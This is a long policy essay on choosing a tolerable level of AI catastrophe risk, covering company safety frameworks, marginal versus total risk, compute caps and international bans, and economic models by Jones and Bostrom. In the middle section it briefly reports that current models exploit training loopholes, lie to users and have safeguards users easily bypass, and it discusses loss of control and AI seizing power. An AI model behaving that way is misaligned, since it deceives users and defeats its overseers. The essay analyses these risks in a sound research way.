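One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. This is the closest thing in the frameworks to a chosen level of protection. Almost every company scored under 10% on setting a risk tolerance.

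| Company | Harm the framework describes | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud on a large scale | 22% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 13% |
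| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with no definition | Under 10% |

No company combined the harm with a probability. OpenAI describes the severity precisely, but its framework does not make clear whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of thousands of deaths or only a 1 in a million chance. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues aims of its own. xAI's figures covered misuse but not loss of control, the outcome that worries many researchers most.

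Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a tolerance for two reasons. First, a company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it picks, but outsiders cannot examine it. This is the circularity objection applied to companies. Second, a stated tolerance lets outsiders notice when a company relaxes it.

xAI illustrates the second. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out. Outsiders could see the change only because the company had published the draft.

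The frameworks also include little about whether the safeguards work well enough. No company committed to a measurable standard for protecting a released model against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past its refusals. None showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the residual risk within a stated tolerance. Without this evidence, the level test cannot be applied, even to a company's own level.

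The study scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and gave credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality. The scores depend on the researchers' judgment, and SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. These limits probably had little effect on the finding on probabilities, because a reader can check whether a document contains a probability.

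### Marginal risk in place of absolute risk

Many developers measure the risk of a new model against a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to that baseline, and absolute risk is the total. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies choose different baselines, including what people can do without AI, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models.

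A commitment can loosen when a developer counts only the risk it adds to what others have already created. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that if another developer released a model with dangerous abilities and no equivalent safeguards, it might lower its own required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta promised to stop development only where a model would "uniquely enable" one of its listed outcomes, so the promise might not cover a second model with the same ability.

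The reasoning is sensible for a single decision by one company. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. The reasoning causes trouble when many companies apply it repeatedly.

Suppose a legislature sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills millions of people. Each company releases a model if it adds no more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk from the models already available. Ten companies each release two models a year, each model adds the full 1 in 100,000, and all of them stay in use. The first ten releases use up the limit. The total risk is 20 in 100,000 after one year, twice the limit, and 60 in 100,000 after three years, six times the limit, although every release passed its test.

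These additions would overlap if several models helped the same attackers in the same way. But even if half of each addition were a duplicate, the total would reach three times the limit after three years. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, in which absolute risk rises across the industry while each company reports only a small change.

The baseline can also move because companies imitate each other. Suppose ten companies each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If all ten keep strong safeguards, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year. If even one drops them, attackers use that company's model and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The first company to drop its safeguards adds almost all of the extra risk, so the other nine can then drop theirs and truthfully report that they added almost no risk.

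Once the other nine companies have removed their safeguards, the first company can also say that its marginal risk is zero, because restoring its own safeguards would make no difference while nine unprotected models remain. The total risk is then a hundred times what it was, though no company has a marginal risk above zero. Real attackers don't always find the weakest model, so a careful company usually does some good even alone. But the example shows why a limit on marginal risk cannot replace a limit on total risk.

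The level test would lead to a different measure, a rule that binds all ten companies. That rule achieves the chosen level, but a rule for only one company is unsuitable because its safeguards cannot achieve that level if the other nine have none. A level of protection against this kind of harm therefore has to cover the whole industry, and no company can adopt one by itself.

Other industries can compare new systems with a baseline more safely. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. When a railway replaces its signals with equally safe ones, the total risk stays the same. A new AI model is often used alongside older ones, so it can add to the total risk even if it is equally safe. Developers also cannot take back a model they have published for anyone to download.

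Limits on marginal risk could still achieve a chosen level of protection if the added risks had to fit within a fixed total. British regulators did this when they divided Concorde's risk limit among its possible failures. A regulator could divide a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year among at most 100 models, allowing each 1 in a million. After that, a new model would have to wait until an old one went out of use, or the regulator would have to cut every model's share. Someone would need to track the total across all companies using a shared baseline, which Ziosi and colleagues report the industry lacks.

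The risks from a single model should also be added together. Frameworks usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately. If the limit for each were 5 in 100,000 a year, a model with a risk of 4 in 100,000 in each category would meet all three limits, although its total risk would be 12 in 100,000. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often don't specify how they would combine such risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a model.

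### Borrowing a number

Some researchers have looked to older industries for a probability limit. Ziosi and colleagues repeat two examples, the FAA's limit for aircraft and a British one for nuclear plants. British regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Supporters of such comparisons can reasonably argue that a technology that might kill millions should not face a looser standard than a power station.

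The numbers don't carry over to AI unchanged, though. As Kent's reasoning about colliders implies, a probability that is broadly acceptable for one person living near a reactor would be alarming for an AI system that could kill everyone. An authority would also have to say whether its limit applied to a model, a company or the whole world, because fifty AI models that each met the upper British figure could together present a risk of 1 in 200 a year.

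Jackson and colleagues describe an approach without numbers, based on the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons outright instead of managing their risk. Applied to AI, it would produce red lines that no developer may cross. A red line may be easier for an inspector to apply than a probability, as the Delaney clause was at first, provided people can agree on how to tell when it has been crossed.

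Proposals for safety cases fall between the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who want developers to use safety cases to argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable threshold for as long as a model is in use. Someone still has to set that threshold, and a developer that sets its own decides how much risk is acceptable from its own model.

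### Whose level it is

The FAA sets the limit on acceptable risk for aircraft, but AI companies have mostly chosen their own. Stelling and colleagues scored almost all of these companies at 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to include the public in that decision, for example through panels of people with different interests.

Elections may help set the level of protection. Transformer, the newsletter that published the comparison of the three bills, also reported a poll in December 2026 in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. A slowdown is a measure, and people can favour it while accepting very different levels of risk. One voter might want AI companies to go slower until the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 1,000, and another until it is below 1 in a billion. Both would tell the pollster they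 support a slowdown, but they would disagree about when it should end.

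## What near-zero tolerance for AI catastrophe would require

Suppose a legislature settles how much AI risk is too much by capping the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at 1 in a million a year. It could then apply the level test to AI as other regulators apply it to salmon or insecticides.

### Writing the limit down

Nobody can apply the limit until the legislature has defined the catastrophe. At California's threshold of 50 deaths, a limit of 1 in a million a year would be extremely strict, since accidents with ordinary chemicals kill that many people far more often. The same limit is less strict than it looks for human extinction, because with eight billion people alive it allows 8,000 expected deaths a year. Kent thought no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. A limit on extinction alone would also not cover an AI system that permanently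 took power from people but left them alive. The limit here is assumed to cover both outcomes.

A limit on the risk of catastrophe needs to specify a period as well as an outcome. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a risk of about 1% over a century, while a limit of 1 in a million a year allows about 1 in 10,000.

Yearly limits suit hazards that recur, such as floods. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, might instead be a gamble that humanity takes only once. A launch with a one-off extinction risk of 1 in 20,000 would carry fifty times the risk allowed in a year but only half of that allowed in a century. The legislature has to decide whether a developer may use up decades of the allowance in a single launch.

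A near-zero limit on risk also has to specify which countries' AI systems it covers. A government can enforce a limit on the risk from models built on its own territory. But a catastrophe caused by a foreign model could kill its people too, so a limit meant to protect them has to include foreign models.

### When the limit is in jeopardy

With a limit this low, almost any estimate that takes the danger seriously will show that the chosen level of protection is in jeopardy, which is the Commission's trigger for precaution. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

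Spread over a century, a 5% risk is about 500 in a million a year, or 500 times the limit. A sceptic who gives those researchers a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and sees no danger otherwise, would still put the risk at 5 in a million a year, five times the limit. To conclude that AI is within the limit, the sceptic would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the researchers are wrong.

Few people are that confident, so an opponent of restrictions does better to argue that the scenario deserves no weight at all. The judges in *Pfizer* barred authorities from acting on purely hypothetical risks. The opponent can argue that nobody has built a superintelligence, and that a survey records researchers' beliefs rather than evidence that the danger exists.

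Supporters of restrictions answer with evidence from existing models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that developers cannot read a model's goals from its billions of internal numbers or set those goals by hand. Models exploit loopholes in their training tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to stop them, and users get past the models' safeguards fairly easily. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence.

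Their evidence shows that developers do not fully control the models they have. The claim that this could lead to extinction is an inference about systems that do not yet exist. That inference would probably still meet the *Pfizer* standard, which does not require conclusive proof, and the Commission's guidance allows for credible minority views.

Once officials accept a scenario as credible, the size of the risk hardly matters, because a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 threatens the limit just as surely as one of 1 in 10. Both sides therefore have good reason to fight over which experts and which kinds of evidence to admit.

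### Which measures can be shown to reach it

The legislature could choose from several measures, ranging from reporting duties to prohibition. Officials need an upper bound on the residual risk under each measure, and they have to drop any measure for which nobody can supply a low enough bound.

Reporting duties would not meet a near-zero tolerance for AI catastrophe. The government learns what companies are doing, which helps it use other measures, but the model remains as dangerous as before.

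Testing before release can do more. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass ten such tests in a row about 35% of the time, and one with a 20% risk about 11% of the time. Evaluators would need about three million passes in a row to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in a million.

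Evaluators can also look at what a model is able to do. If it plainly lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe, they can bound its risk without three million trials. That argument works for weak models but not for the most capable ones, and Scher and colleagues add that the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear.

A licensing authority could require a safety case for those models. Suppose the developer's safety case estimates the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the limit. If there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed, and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to the yearly risk. The total is then about 100 times the limit, and the developer's estimate contributes almost nothing to it.

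Given that 1% risk of catastrophe if the safety case is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 11,000 to pass. Two independent safety cases, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, would bring the total risk down to 1.1 in a million, which is still slightly too high. Three would bring it well below the limit. But all three would probably rely on the same theory of how a model behaves in situations unlike its training, so one mistake in that theory could invalidate all three.

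Limits on computing power avoid this difficulty by keeping anyone from building a system that would need such a case. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban's threshold is lower than the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Scher and colleagues set it so low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities.

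But a fixed cap would become less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at the cap in five years would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The government would have to lower the cap every year or restrict research on algorithms as well, which Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose.

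That leaves prohibition, which the Commission said may sometimes be the "sole possible response". The level test would not justify prohibiting all AI. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. If a ban on training more powerful general models protects people equally well, a wider ban is excessive. For systems that could plausibly cause extinction, however, licensing might keep the risk to 1 in a million, but officials could not show that it or any other measure milder than prohibition would.

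### A ban in one country

A national ban can meet a limit that covers only models built at home, but if the limit covers the total risk to the country's people, the ban fails as soon as somebody abroad builds the same system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

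Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and that someone will build it within ten years. The risk then averages 1% a year. An American ban that delays this by six months lowers the average to about 0.95% a year, still 9,500 times the limit. Such a ban alone therefore falls far short of the chosen level of protection and is as unsuitable as a rule that binds one AI company out of ten.

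A short national pause may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Under the risk-size test, a small reduction in risk can justify a small burden, whereas the level test does not count a reduction from 1% to 0.95%. Bostrom regards a leading developer using up its lead on extra safety work as a relatively attractive kind of pause, because it needs no enforcement agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he warns that a pause can shift development to less scrupulous builders, which would raise the risk.

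Only an agreement among all the countries able to build such systems could achieve this level of protection. Scher and colleagues have drafted one, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help monitor the few thousand to tens of thousands of people with the skills for the forbidden research. If a country broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its project by other means.

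The agreement would have to be extremely reliable. If a successful secret project had a 10% chance of causing extinction, the chance of one succeeding would have to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year to keep the yearly risk of extinction below 1 in a million. No record of inspections could show that the chance was that low. Even if the coalition trusted its inspectors to let a project through only once in 1,000 years, which would be generous, the remaining risk of extinction would be 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% over a century.

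On these assumptions, even a worldwide ban cannot be shown to meet the limit, so no measure qualifies as proportionate under the level test. The legislature would have to loosen the limit or settle for the measure that comes closest to it. Choosing 1 in a million would still have ruled out a national ban presented as full protection.

Diplomacy is still far from what near-zero tolerance would require. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should make major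 military decisions involving AI, but that neither side explained how this would work. These agreements don't limit what anyone may build, but they resemble the opening stage that Scher and colleagues recommend, in which countries build confidence and share information before they accept restrictions.

### The case for taking the risk

Under the level test, costs matter only when comparing measures that reach the chosen level of protection. Economists and philosophers who start from costs and benefits arrive at very different limits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; published in an economics journal in 2024) asked what one-off chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

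Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year, giving somewhat less weight to later years. He does this for a world without advanced AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year, and again for a world with it, where consumption grows by 10%. Let *U₀* be the total without AI, *U₁* the total with AI if it goes well, and *δ* the probability that AI kills everyone at the start. Using AI is worthwhile if (1 − *δ*) × *U₁* is greater than *U₀*, so the highest acceptable risk is

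*δ** = 1 − *U₀* / *U₁*

The result depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2 or 3, wellbeing rises towards a fixed ceiling. Jones used American figures to value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. He also tried an extreme version in which AI makes consumption infinite at once, and versions in which AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

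| *γ* | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the near-total gambles in the top row unappealing and puts more trust in the lower two. In those rows, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only a few per cent, because people who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more. Longer life changes the result because it is in "the same units" as extinction. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) says that whether a person dies of cancer or from AI, only the total risk matters.

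Giving more weight to the distant future does not always lower the model's acceptable risk. With almost no discounting and no gain in lifespan, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption at *γ* = 3 falls to 0.9%. If the death rate is halved, it rises to 91%, because the many future generations would live longer too.

The smallest figure in the table, 1.9%, is 190 times the legislature's limit even when spread over a century. Jones warned that the model's inputs are uncertain and said he was not judging whether to stop AI. He also conceded that the model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

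In his 2025 paper, Jones assumed that AI will arrive and asked how much to spend to make it safer. He started with the pandemic, when Americans gave up almost 4% of national income to fight a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part.

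People who cared only about their own lives should then spend 15.8% of national income every year on reducing the risk. Jones reran the model 10 million times with other values and got an average of 8.1%. In a third of the runs the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These sums are enormous, but the best budget in the main example still leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction over the decade, about 670 times the legislature's limit. Even unlimited spending would leave a risk 500 times the limit. A legislature that believed these numbers and kept its limit would have to stop AI, which this model does not include as an option.

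### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom goes further than Jones in a 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal heart disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years of life. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

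Bostrom also considers how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when another year's improvement in safety no longer outweighs the deaths that would occur that year. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by a fifth each year, his formula gives a wait of about 3.2 years, by which time the risk is almost 10%. Starting at 50% would lengthen the wait but leave the risk at launch the same, because that depends on the speed of safety research and on death rates.

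Waiting until the risk fell to 1 in a million would take about 55 years at that pace. Under Bostrom's assumptions, roughly three quarters of the people alive today would die before then. Average remaining life would be about 390 years, compared with about 1,170 for the early launch and 40 if nobody ever launched.

In Bostrom's richer models, the best choice is usually a modest delay too. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that could become a superintelligence, because they can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. Greater caution about risk lengthens the best delay somewhat. A cure for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would lengthen it more, since fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy,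 but the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Whether a level can forbid the trade

Defenders of a fixed level of protection can accept this arithmetic and still reject the launch. A heart patient consents to surgery, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Bostrom himself shows that the old, the sick and the poor would gain from an earlier launch, and the young and comfortable from a later one. Fixed levels exist partly to stop some people from imposing a large risk on others merely because the expected benefits outweigh the harms overall. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and Bostrom's calculation gives them no weight.

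The counter-reply is that a ban also imposes risks. Someone who dies during a fifty-year ban from a cancer that a superintelligence would have cured did not consent to that either. A ban could also keep the risk of other catastrophes higher than it would be with AI. Suppose engineered pandemics and nuclear war together have a 10 in 100,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and that advanced AI would halve this while adding 1 in 100,000 of its own. Allowing AI would reduce the total to 6 in 100,000, but a limit of 1 in a million on the risk from AI alone would require a ban and leave the total at 10 in 100,000.

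The level therefore has to cover the total risk of extinction. Otherwise it can make people less safe, as a ban does when it drives them to a deadlier substitute, but on a larger scale. In this example, the total risk would exceed 1 in a million with or without AI, so the legislature would have to choose a looser limit. But the claim that AI would halve the other dangers needs the same scrutiny as the claim that it is safe. If a safety case has a 1% chance of being flawed, a forecast of benefits from a system that nobody has built is hardly more reliable.

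It is harder to decide whether the limit should count ordinary deaths. Ageing and disease kill about 0.8% of the world's population each year, so a limit of 1 in a million could not include them. A legislature can reasonably leave them out because humanity survives them. It would then be deciding that preventing extinction matters more than a possible cure for ageing, a value judgment that neither Jones's model nor Bostrom's can settle. The level test would still require the legislature to look for a milder ban that protects equally well, and one that exempted specialised medical AI would recover part of the lost medical benefit.

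Enforcement has its own dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that a worldwide halt would require a global body with dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring, but reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

### What would lift the ban

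The Commission tied the end of a precautionary measure to the chosen level of protection, and the best-known proposal for a ban on superintelligence also sets conditions for ending the ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". By mid-2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

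Signatories describe the statement differently. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His comment is in the launch announcement, which the institute republished as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026). Both descriptions fit, since the prohibition would apply from the start and end when the conditions were met.

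The scientific consensus condition requires evidence but does not set an acceptable level of risk. Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that the acceptable risk should be very low but not zero. With a limit of 1 in a million, the consensus would have to be nearly unanimous. Suppose 95 in 100 experts put the risk of a launch at zero and the other five put it at 10%. Their average estimate is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the limit. Most people would call that a broad consensus, but it would not justify lifting the ban unless somebody could show that the five were wrong.

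Public buy-in is a different kind of condition, because public support doesn't show how dangerous a system is. It makes more sense as a way of choosing the level of protection, with citizens deciding how much risk they accept and scientists judging whether a system meets that level. In the institute's American poll, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That result supports the ban but doesn't show how low the probability of catastrophe would have to be to end it. A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions.

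A ban can also block the research needed to lift it. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that ruled out superintelligence forever. He was worried by the "until proven safe" condition because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Bostrom's expectation that safety work goes fastest on the finished system supports this concern. Scher and colleagues answer that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

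Their own conditions for lifting restrictions are more concrete than the Statement's. They suggest requiring a years-long record of solved problems in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want an established consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Researchers could build much of that record on weaker systems. But the methods would still have to work on a stronger one, and if the acceptable risk is 1 in a million, even a small doubt that they would is too much.

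Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each generation gains by waiting a few more decades, and the next finds its own reasons to do the same. A legislature could guard against this by making the ban expire on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it, and by publishing current risk estimates before each vote.

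## Why debates about AI precaution confuse the two tests

Legislators voting on renewing a ban on superintelligence would hear both sides call their position proportionate. Supporters might mean that nothing milder would keep the risk low enough, while opponents might mean that the risk is too small to justify a ban. Each side could be right by its own test. European law adds to the confusion because its drafters have used the idea of proportionality for three different comparisons.

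### One word, three comparisons

*Title I Common Provisions* of the Treaty on European Union limits the EU's own action, which "shall not exceed what is necessary" to achieve the Treaties' objectives. The rule does not mention risk, and it applies to fishing quotas as much as to dangerous products.

The European Commission's 2000 guidance has the same structure, with a level of protection as the objective. Its summary defines proportionality as "tailoring measures to the chosen level of protection".

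*Recital 26* of the AI Act uses the same verb for a different comparison. To make the rules "proportionate and effective", it calls for an approach that would "tailor" them to "the intensity and scope of the risks". A recital explains a law's purpose and imposes no duties, but *Article 56*, on codes of practice for general-purpose models, also calls for measures that are "proportionate to the risks" and take account of how severe and probable those risks are.

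| Text | What must be proportionate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| EU treaty | Any EU action | The objective |
| Commission guidance of 2000 | Precautionary measures | The chosen level of protection |
| AI Act, recital 26 and Article 56 | Rules for AI systems and measures against systemic risks | The size of the risk |

Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that helps to enforce the Act, makes the last comparison when it explains in *Risk levels* that the higher the risk, "the stricter the regulation". This usually holds under the level test too, because a larger risk needs a larger reduction to reach the same level. That is one reason why people rarely notice which test they are using.

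The slogan and the level test lead to different rules when a large risk is easy to remove. Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a fatal leak, and a cheap valve that the system cannot override cuts this to 1 in a million. If the chosen level of protection allows a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the valve is enough and any further rule is excessive. A regulator who followed the slogan would put the plant in the strictest category because the risk without the valve is large.

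Suppose another system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody and no safeguard reduces it. The level test requires the authority to take that system off the market, although it started out a hundred times safer than the plant. A careful cost-benefit calculation would also choose the valve for the plant, but it might well leave the second system on sale.

### How lawyers and officials join them

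*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) separates two uses of risk in law that the AI Act combines. Risk can be the reason for regulating at all, or regulators can use risk scores to decide how strict the rules should be.

They describe the Act's approach as two rounds of weighing. Lawmakers first weigh a system's possible harm against its purpose to estimate the risk without regulation. For instance, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions but allows this for medical and security purposes, even though the intrusion is just as great. Lawmakers then weigh how much regulation would reduce the risk against the burden on companies and regulators, and ban the system, impose conditions on it or leave it alone.

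This is the risk-size test with a wider list of costs and benefits. But Gasiola and colleagues also write that the Act keeps risks below an acceptable threshold, as a level of protection would. They then define the accepted risk as "the residual risk after the regulatory intervention". The circularity objection fully applies to that definition, because any risk a rule leaves then counts as accepted.

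Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a method of calculation that puts their system in a lower category. When rules depend on the size of the unmitigated risk, a company benefits from understating it. Under the level test, companies would instead be tempted to overstate how well their safeguards work, so inspectors would need to check different evidence.

Other lawyers complain that the Act is not risk-based enough, because it sorts systems into fixed categories and gives their benefits too little weight. Some argue that the treaty's rule on proportionality requires officials to correct this by matching duties more closely to risks. The treaty alone does not support that argument, because a strict rule may be necessary even where the risk is modest if the EU's objective is a demanding level of protection.

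Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, come closer to separating the comparisons. Several of them work at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They consider when the EU may require a developer to run a particular test on a model. The test must be suitable, meaning that it is informative enough about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test is equally informative. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its value.

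They apply this to the danger that criminals use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, evaluators show the model the code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even then is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws, gives the most reliable statistics and appears to cost the most. Each test provides some information that neither of the others can provide at lower cost, so each is necessary for a regulator who wants that much information.

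Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest test and moving to harder ones until evaluators are adequately confident in their estimate. They present this as a way "to reconcile proportionality with precaution" and cite the Commission's 2000 guidance. Someone therefore has to decide how much confidence is enough, which is much like choosing a level of protection.

In that guidance, however, proportionality is one of the conditions a precautionary measure must meet, so precaution and proportionality don't need to be reconciled. They conflict only if "proportionate" means "matched to the estimated risk", because a poorly understood risk may then seem to justify very little.

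### Both tests in one code

The Code of Practice for the most advanced models contains both ideas. In the preamble to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise a "Principle of Proportionality to Systemic Risks", under which the degree of scrutiny, and especially the detail of documents and reports, should match the risk. Four paragraphs later, they recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

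The drafters concluded from precaution only that companies should extrapolate current trends in AI adoption and development when they identify risks. That is sensible, but it is caution in assessing a risk, which the Commission distinguished in 2000 from the precautionary principle. The preamble does not cover how precaution should affect the choice of safeguards.

The commitments that follow work more like the level test, because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The drafters also wrote that a company deserves recognition if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, which resembles the search for a less restrictive alternative.

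The combination can work if companies use the size of the risk to decide how much paperwork to produce, and their acceptance criteria to decide whether to release a model. But the preamble also applies proportionality to the "mitigation" of risks. A company could cite that word to justify weak safeguards against an unlikely catastrophe, even if the remaining risk exceeded its own criteria. The commitments give the AI Office good grounds to reject that argument, provided the criteria are precise enough to show whether a risk exceeds them.

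### Arguing from a low probability

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that a pause would be disproportionate because catastrophe is improbable. They are using the risk-size test, and the argument can succeed, but whether it does also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, what would be lost by pausing and how much of the risk a pause would remove.

Suppose a pause costs the world $1 trillion a year and removes the whole risk of human extinction from AI. With eight billion people alive and each death valued at $10 million, the pause pays for itself if the risk is above 1 in 80,000 a year. At 1 in 100,000, opponents of the pause are right that it costs too much. At 1 in 10,000, the benefit is eight times the cost. Most people would call both risks improbable. If the pause removed only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 1 in 4,000.

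Under the level test, calling a risk "improbable" means little without a limit to compare it with. Both risks exceed a limit of 1 in a million a year but not one of 1 in 1,000. To use this test against the pause, an opponent has to argue for the looser limit or show that a milder measure would meet the stricter one.

Some opponents go further and deny that there is any risk to estimate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissing the scenarios behind a Californian bill as having "no basis in reality". The bill would have required developers to assess their most powerful models and take reasonable care over safeguards. If the group were right, neither test would support any measure, since precaution requires a credible risk. But this is a claim about the evidence, and people who go on to argue that the probability is low have accepted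 that there is a risk to estimate.

### Arguing from a high probability

Supporters of a pause can point to estimates from inside the industry. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He also judged current models to be low-risk.

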